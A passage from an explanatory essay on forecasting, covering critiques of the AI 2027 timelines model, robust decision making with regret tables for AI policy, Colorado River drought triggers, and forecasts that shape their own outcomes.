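The forecasters' estimates of the threshold differed by a factor of 80. With a constant doubling time, that difference puts their forecasts 28 months apart, but on the 10% curve it puts them only 8 months apart, which makes two very different opinions look like near agreement.

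### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. It cites a Reddit user who ran the forecasters' code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median arrival date for the superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

The most likely date survived because doublings speed up under the formula. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. On the accelerating curve they take 44 months, and the horizon then goes from 15 minutes to infinity in the next month.

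Lifland and Jurkovic expected acceleration partly because they thought going from one-week to one-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-hour to one-week tasks. titotal doubted this, because AI systems learn from examples and there are far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones. Lifland and Jurkovic also argued that companies now release models sooner after training them. This counts against acceleration, since it makes recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. The 10% was a fixed number with no range, although the result depends heavily on it.

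The simulation also assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research, and that this effect would grow. When titotal ran that part of the model backwards in time, it implied that research in 2025 was progressing about 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI was 3% to 30%.

The forecasters preferred their other method, which began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They fitted an S-curve to past scores to estimate when AI would match the best human result. They had to assume the curve's ceiling because they could not estimate it from the scores alone. Each forecaster then entered a range of dates into the simulation by hand, rather than using the date from the curve. Lifland said the curve had "informed" these ranges. Jurkovic's most likely date was in 2025, earlier than the curve's entire 80% range. titotal first wrote that the forecasters had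 left the hand-entered dates out of their write-up, then corrected this because a table listed them.

The graph most people saw had no connection to either method. It showed a smooth curve through METR's data, with each doubling 15% easier than the last, while the simulation used 10%. Members of the team had shared versions of it online and compared new AI models with it.

### Concessions and defence

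Lifland and AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied within days. They thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for the mistakes found, and promised to correct the write-up. Lifland checked the graph against real runs of the simulation and agreed it did not represent them. He first said the critique would not move the team's overall median much, but later added that the resulting changes plausibly could.

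They still defended the conclusion, arguing that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, that nobody had published a better forecast, and that a model should include a best guess about every factor that matters. titotal thought the extra factors made the model worse, because METR had only 11 data points and the full calculation needed at least nine parameters. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, a longer answer published later in 2025, rejected most of the criticisms and denied that the mistakes together made the model a bad one.

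Their conclusion did not depend on the curve that runs to infinity. One of titotal's alternatives extends the faster doubling rate of 2024 and 2025 with no acceleration, and it passes Jurkovic's threshold in the middle of 2027 and Lifland's in the middle of 2029. This supports 2027 as a possibility, but it also means the simulation added little to the case for 2027 beyond what extending the trend on METR's chart in a straight line would show.

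### The forecasts since

A June 2025 update on the AI 2027 website gave the 10% figure a range and moved the median for the superhuman coder about two years later, to 2030. On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model that covers both the arrival of advanced AI and the speed of progress afterwards. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

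This model still relied on time horizons at first, though the group acknowledged that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August 2026 the forecasters therefore added two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up programmers at AI companies.

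Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. He had chosen the inputs before calculating the results, which makes the agreement more convincing, but the inputs all came from one person with one general view of AI. The group said it might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. Agreement between three people working separately would have been stronger evidence.

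The group also compared its scenario with events. In February 2026 it found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. By August its estimate was 70% to 90%. The rise is hard to interpret because the group had dropped some older predictions from the comparison, and because the result depends on which measures it includes. The group also noted clear misses. For example, the scenario predicted that the Chinese government would take over the country's AI projects, which had not happened by the middle of 2026. The group calculated that the automated coder would arrive in the middle of 2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

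The group moved its dates earlier in November 2026, so its best estimates have now shifted by years in both directions within 18 months. Much of this movement is a sensible response to new evidence, but its size is a better guide to the uncertainty than the precision of the simulation's results.

### Checks a reader can run

A reader without the code can start as Keepin did, by trying to reproduce the published answer with a calculator from the three or four inputs that seem to matter. If that works, the model is only calculating the direct consequences of its inputs, and those inputs need the scrutiny. This is not a fault in itself. The results of a cohort model of cars also follow directly from its inputs, but those come from registration records rather than guesstimates.

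The same check works on one part of a model at a time, by removing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, as with the RE-Bench curve, the step adds detail without affecting the answer, however much data went into it. Switching off GATE's components one by one would have shown its reviewer Ryan Greenblatt which of them mattered.

Changing the inputs is the next thing to try. The changes should be as large as the real uncertainty, and they should alter the order of competing options, which IIASA's doubling of every cost did not. Kokotajlo's estimates of coding uplift are easy to test this way, because a simple version of the model fits on one line:

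months to the automated coder = *D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Here *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at which the automated coder arrives, and *D* is the number of months uplift minus one takes to double. In August 2026 his values were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *D* = 5.

| Change | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| Today's uplift is 1.04, roughly his lower bound | 44 | Spring 2030 |
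| Uplift doubles every 3.5 months, as adjusted staff surveys at Anthropic suggest | 15 | Late 2027 |
| The automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | Autumn 2028 |

The answer moves by a sensible amount, and in the right direction, each time. These changes also show that better evidence on how much AI speeds up programmers today would help most. A reader should worry if a tiny change flips the answer, as with the choice between breeders and ordinary reactors, because the answer then depends on something nobody can measure that finely. It is also worrying if the answer barely moves after an absurd change, like a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, because it then does not depend on the evidence.

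The choice of curve adds uncertainty beyond that in the inputs. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the same METR data, and they fitted about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months of work in that year. Six curves, some of which leave out early data points for a plausible-sounding reason, put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. If a published range comes from varying the numbers inside one formula, a reader can test it by fitting a second formula. If the second formula's answer falls outside the range, the range is too narrow.

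Early data rarely settle which growth curve is right. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, three doublings take 13.5 months. If each doubling is instead 10% shorter than the last, they take 12.2 months. That difference of five or six weeks is shorter than the time between major model releases.

Past data can still expose a bad model. Modellers can start the calculation a few years earlier, using only what people knew then, and compare the result with events. They can also run it backwards, as titotal did. Keepin noted that the IIASA team had apparently never tested its models on the years after 1973, when energy use changed abruptly. But the test has to run long enough to reach the disputed part of the forecast. IIASA's nuclear figures would have passed a ten-year test, because the growth that failed to happen was forecast for after 1990. Similarly, if an AI model assumes a speed-up once AI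 can do most research, a good fit to 2023–2025 is little evidence for that speed-up.

### When a flawed model beats a guess

Keepin could trace the breeder result to $3 because IIASA had published 570 pages about its models and their data. titotal could find the infinity in the AI 2027 forecasters' model because they had published their code. Neither could have checked a hunch this way. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, another critic praises the critique and reports running the same simulation with the probability of the accelerating curve set to about zero. Anyone who distrusts one assumption in an open model can replace it and keep the rest.

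Published numbers also let people compare rival scenarios later. In 1984 Schrattenholzer complained that no critic had offered an alternative to the IIASA scenarios in comparable form. Goldemberg and three colleagues did so in 1988, projecting world energy use of 7.9 billion tonnes of oil equivalent in 2020. The world had already passed that figure by 1990. Their scenario described a future they considered desirable, so the gap shows how far the world was from their path rather than a failed forecast.

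This defence works only if readers treat the numbers as guesses. AI 2027's website drew almost a million visitors within weeks, most of whom can't have read the code. titotal had seen people base life decisions on the forecast. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, and senators will hear the dates without the discussion of nanoseconds.

A model can also lend support to a decision that somebody already wants. Keepin describes a 1966 German study that found breeder reactors would be clearly cheaper than ordinary ones. The government used the study to justify spending 96 million marks on two prototypes. It later emerged that the analysts had tuned some of the inputs to favour the breeder. Officials would have found it harder to get the money by saying only that breeders seemed promising.

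A forecaster can publish a guess instead of an elaborate model, or alongside one. Lifland published his alongside the original AI 2027 model. The model's median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but he distrusted it and gave 2030 as his own. In August 2026 he still thought his own date looked better. Three months later he and his colleagues expected AI able to replace human researchers in 2027. If they are right, the model's date was too late and his own was even further off.

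## Choosing policies that hold up across scenarios

A government that must decide on AI rules this year cannot wait to see whether the AI 2027 model or Lifland's own guess came closer. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey met a similar problem when they reviewed old energy forecasts. In Berkeley Lab's *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002), they advised planners who cannot foresee the key variables to "adopt strategies that are less dependent on forecasts". This advice matters most under deep uncertainty, when decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities.

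### Starting from the plan

In robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, instead of the usual approach of predicting the future and choosing a plan to suit it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes four steps, which RAND followed in its work for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California.

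The first step is to agree on goals, uncertainties and options. The agency's 2005 plan would have met growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but it did not account for climate change. The agency defined failure as a total cost, including the cost of shortages, at least 20% above the original estimate.

RAND then ran a computer model of the region's water supply to 2030 for 200 cases. Each case combined different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water, the use of water-saving technology and how well the agency would meet its targets. The plan failed in about 120 of them but, as with other ensembles, that share is not the probability that the plan will fail.

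In the third step, the analysts used scenario discovery to find what the failures had in common. Of six uncertain factors, three mattered, and only when they occurred together: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less of it soaking into the aquifers, and larger climate effects on imported water than expected. The managers could see what would make their plan fail without having to agree on a climate forecast.

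The last step is to compare alternatives and, if necessary, start again with a better plan. In one alternative, the agency would make the same early investments but check the gap between supply and demand every five years and act if it grew too large. This cut the failures from about 120 to 30. More recycling and more storage of water for dry years cut them to 25. Other plans removed almost all the failures but were harder to carry out, so the agency chose the plan with 25.

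Nearly all of the improvement came from the promise to check and adjust, but this result is from RAND's model, which assumes managers will notice the gap and act on it.

The method can also show which assumption is behind a dispute. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, which it later did. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors and found that the guarantee saved money at almost any other level of compensation.

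### Regret in three AI futures

Analysts often compare policies by their regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done there:

regret of policy *a* in future *x* = value of the best policy in *x* − value of *a* in *x*

Suppose a government is choosing between three AI policies. It could wait until harm appears. It could take a staged approach, with testing and reporting now and stricter rules ready in case AI reaches certain abilities. Or it could require a licence for every large training run straight away. The values in the table are invented, and the regret is in brackets.

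| Policy | Progress stalls | Steady progress | Very fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 (0) | 90 (0) | 0 (75) | 75 |
| Staged rules | 85 (15) | 80 (10) | 60 (15) | 15 |
| Strict licensing now | 40 (60) | 55 (35) | 75 (0) | 60 |

If officials think steady progress is most likely and plan only for that, they will wait. Staged rules have the smallest maximum regret because they are close to the best choice in all three futures, though not the best in any.

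Based on the table, staged rules have the highest average value whenever the probability of very fast progress is between 20% and 62%, however the rest is divided between the other two futures. Somebody would have to put the probability outside that range to reject them. Two ministers who put it at 25% and 60% can therefore vote for the same bill, even though they disagree a great deal about AI.

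Regret is only one measure of robustness. The water agency instead counted the cases in which a plan performed acceptably. If the government needs a value of at least 50, staged rules are acceptable in all three futures, but if it needs at least 70, they are acceptable in two, the same number as waiting.

### Triggers on the Colorado River

Staged rules work only if somebody notices that conditions have changed. Planners call the quantity they watch a signpost and the value that sets off an action a trigger. One signpost on the Colorado River is the level of Lake Mead. Under rules adopted in 2007, the federal government cuts deliveries to Arizona and Nevada when it expects the lake to fall to 1,075 feet above sea level, and cuts them further at 1,050 and 1,025 feet.

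Nobody appears to have counted how often planners in different fields act on their triggers. On the Colorado River, the government did act, declaring the first shortage for 2022 and another for every year since, but the reservoirs kept falling. *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), by the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dams, concludes that the 2007 rules were not robust enough despite near-continuous action against drought. In August 2026, the two lakes together held less water than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026).

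In a 2012 study, the agency, the seven states on the river and RAND had already tested the river's management in 23,508 futures. They found that the downstream states were vulnerable if the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and the flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. From 2012 to 2021, the flow averaged 11.8 million.

The study did change how the agency plans. The Bureau of Reclamation now says that its earlier probability-based projections understated the risk and contributed to weak protection against the drought. It also says that scientists expect a drier river but have no agreed way to put probabilities on future flows. The agency therefore tested its options for replacing the 2007 rules in 400 futures, without ranking the futures by likelihood. In August 2026 the government adopted a ten-year framework under which it expects to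 set new operating rules every two years. Cuts to the downstream states can reach 3 million acre-feet a year, or 40% of their normal 7.5 million. If officials expect Lake Mead to fall below 1,000 feet, they must consult on further cuts.

The method could not settle who should give up water. The states failed to reach a long-term agreement after about four years of talks. *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* (Myskow, 2026) describes deadlock during the river's worst water year on record. *Federal plan makes steep Colorado River water cuts* (Bolster, 2026) reports that the resulting plan makes steep cuts in Arizona, California and Nevada but leaves upstream reductions voluntary. A plan can be robust for the river as a whole and still leave some users far worse off than others, which a regret table with one value per policy does not show.

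### RAND's advice on AI forecasts

Sarma and colleagues want officials to prepare for advanced AI as they would for a crisis over Taiwan. They sort policies by how much each depends on when AI transforms the economy. Technical experts in government, the capacity to test AI systems and forums for international coordination are useful whether that happens in 2030 or 2050. Aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if it happens soon, and a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers makes sense only if it happens late.

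They also base each kind of policy on different evidence. Security rules should respond to what a model can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Labour policy can respond to job losses, but the government has to build the capacity for retraining and unemployment insurance years ahead.

Forecasts would help more with these decisions if forecasters answered conditional questions. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a particular policy would change it, so Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to estimate how the outlook differs under different policies. These estimates can mislead when governments adopt a policy because the risk is already high. Suppose the risk of a major AI-assisted cyberattack is 10% in calm times and 40% in tense ones, and a rule would halve it in either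 case. If governments adopt the rule only in tense times, the correct forecast is 20% if they adopt it and 10% if they don't, which makes a useful rule look harmful. Forecasters therefore need to be asked what the rule would change with everything else held the same.

The review gives two examples of concrete triggers: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume slow progress. A trigger should name the test and the success rate, because test-based estimates of AI's time horizon were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure. At one doubling every 131 days, that gap equals almost two years of progress.

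Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic responses and would instead use indicators to guide regular reassessment. They note that AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks without any single milestone dramatically changing policy. But governments had mostly not promised to do anything when AI reached those milestones, so this history is weak evidence about triggers written into law. Experience on the Colorado River supports automatic responses, because the cuts agreed in advance took place every year, while the long-term deal that needed fresh agreement stalled.

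The review also calls for independent tests of influential forecasting models. Researchers would replicate Biological Anchors, build rival models with a different structure and try to construct scenarios in which a forecast fails. A blogger did much of this for AI 2027, and the review recommends that government and charitable funders routinely support such work. It says forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The review itself does not fully meet that standard, because models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its first draft, under the direction of RAND's researchers.

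### Too many futures to check by hand

*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (Katzke, 2024), from the AI risk research group Convergence Analysis, recommends a similar approach for the most extreme dangers. It suggests testing each strategy in several scenarios and using the results to decide what to forecast. In the table above, the choice between waiting and staged rules depends mainly on whether the chance of very fast progress exceeds about 15–20%, so forecasters could concentrate on that instead of estimating a date for human-level AI.

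Larger sets of scenarios are harder to test this way. Katzke describes a study of European competition law that examined its factors separately because they gave 486 combinations. That can miss important interactions. For example, fast progress might be welcome if AI is easy to control and disastrous if it is not. Another team, whose 14 factors gave 15,116,544 combinations, surveyed experts and used a computer to reduce their answers to four scenarios. Those scenarios are only as good as the experts' forecasts.

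A computer could run a simple model 15 million times, but someone first has to write one that calculates what each policy does in each future. Water engineers have such a model because they know how water moves between reservoirs. Nobody has a comparable model of whether licensing would prevent an AI catastrophe, and running a poor one millions of times would only repeat its errors. For now, people planning for AI will mostly have to use judgement to fill in small tables of how each policy performs in each scenario, then check how much those values can change before a different policy looks best.

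Katzke also wants strategies that keep reducing the risk of catastrophe. If that risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is about 63%, so a policy with little regret after five years could still be bad.

### How the list decides the answer

The result of a regret table depends on which policies and futures it includes. Suppose we add a fourth policy, a worldwide halt to large training runs, worth −50 if progress stalls, −20 if it is steady and 160 if it is very fast. The halt has a maximum regret of 150, so nobody using this rule would choose it. But it raises the best value in the very fast future from 75 to 160, which increases the maximum regret of staged rules from 15 to 100 and that of strict licensing from 60 to 85. Strict licensing is now the robust choice, although the values of both policies are the same as before.

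Leaving out a future matters just as much. Without the column for very fast progress, waiting has no regret. An analyst who drops a future as too far-fetched is also judging its probability, so the dispute between Schneider and the scenario writers recurs on a smaller scale. The best protection is to publish the whole table and let opponents add their own rows and columns.

Hedging also has drawbacks. Staged rules lose 10 to 15 points if AI progress is steady or stalls. Sarma and colleagues list harms from preparing too much, including compliance costs that favour large companies, obstacles to open models and research that never starts. They warn that the argument for caution, taken far enough, can justify almost any spending.

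A cautious government can also run out of time. If AI's abilities double every *D* days and a government needs *r* days to respond, it has to start at

trigger level = level by which the rules must be in force × 2^(−*r* / *D*)

Suppose a government wants stricter rules in force before AI can do tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. If AI's time horizon doubles every 131 days and the rules take a year to pass and enforce, the government has to start when the time horizon reaches 24 hours. If the rules take two years, it has to start at 3.5 hours. Models had reached 3 hours at an 80% success rate by April 2026, so by this measure a government that needs two years should have started already. The Colorado rules took almost three years from the first planning report to the final decision.

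Lawmakers can respond faster by doing the slow part early, for example by passing stricter rules now that take effect only when AI reaches the trigger. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting now with measures that officials can carry out quickly. They concede that if the shortest credible timelines are right, many of the preparations they describe would not be ready in time.

### Forecasts that change what happens

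So far, the futures in the table do not depend on anybody's forecast, but people act on forecasts. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (Göke, Weibezahn and von Hirschhausen, 2021) describes energy scenarios as shared expectations that help governments, investors and researchers work in the same direction. Scenarios need to be credible to have this effect, but not necessarily accurate.

French nuclear power is their clearest example. In the 1970s France expanded its nuclear capacity because prominent scenarios projected that electricity demand would grow fast. The scenarios were wrong about how closely demand followed economic growth, so the state power company promoted electric heating and created the demand itself. Anyone who later compared the projection with the outcome would have given the forecasters too much credit.

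Göke and colleagues also suggest that higher solar projections from the IEA might have encouraged more investment in solar power. This is plausible but hard to test, because solar grew very fast despite the low projections. They argue that the IEA's warnings that its scenarios are not forecasts make no difference, because people treat them as forecasts anyway.

Conflicting expectations can slow investment. Germany aimed to get 65% of its electricity from renewables by 2030, but its policies would have delivered only about 55%, and other groups were calling for up to 100%. Göke and colleagues think the confusion discouraged investment in renewable power, storage and electric transport.

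In a more deliberate case, the computer industry turned Gordon Moore's observation about the steady improvement of chips into a target that companies planned around. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues expect forecasts of advanced AI to have similar effects. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Shared forecast dates could also help researchers and regulators coordinate safety work.

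Stories about an AI race raise the same worry in a more dangerous form. In 2018 the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could do harm even if no race was under way, because it encourages people to cut corners on safety and makes cooperation harder. Something similar happened with nuclear missiles in the late 1950s, when American officials overestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would soon have. Fear of a "missile gap" helped speed up the American programme, but by 1961 satellite photographs showed that the United States was ahead.

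The earlier example of two developers deciding whether to release a risky model early shows how this could happen. Suppose a respected forecaster announces a 60% chance that each will release early, and both believe it. Each then has a 69% chance of releasing early. If the forecaster updates the figure to 69%, the chance rises to 82%, and with further updates it ends up at about 98%. If the first announcement had been 40%, the same process would have led to about 2%.

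It is unclear how far this has happened in AI, because investors and governments also respond to the technology itself. Forecasters can at least reduce the danger by stating what their forecasts assume. A forecaster who writes "the two companies will race" gives each company a reason to move first. Adding "unless they accept outside inspections by 2028" also shows them how to avoid the race. The conditional version is fairer to the forecaster too. If the companies accept inspections and no race follows, the warning may have worked, so the forecast shouldn't count as a miss.
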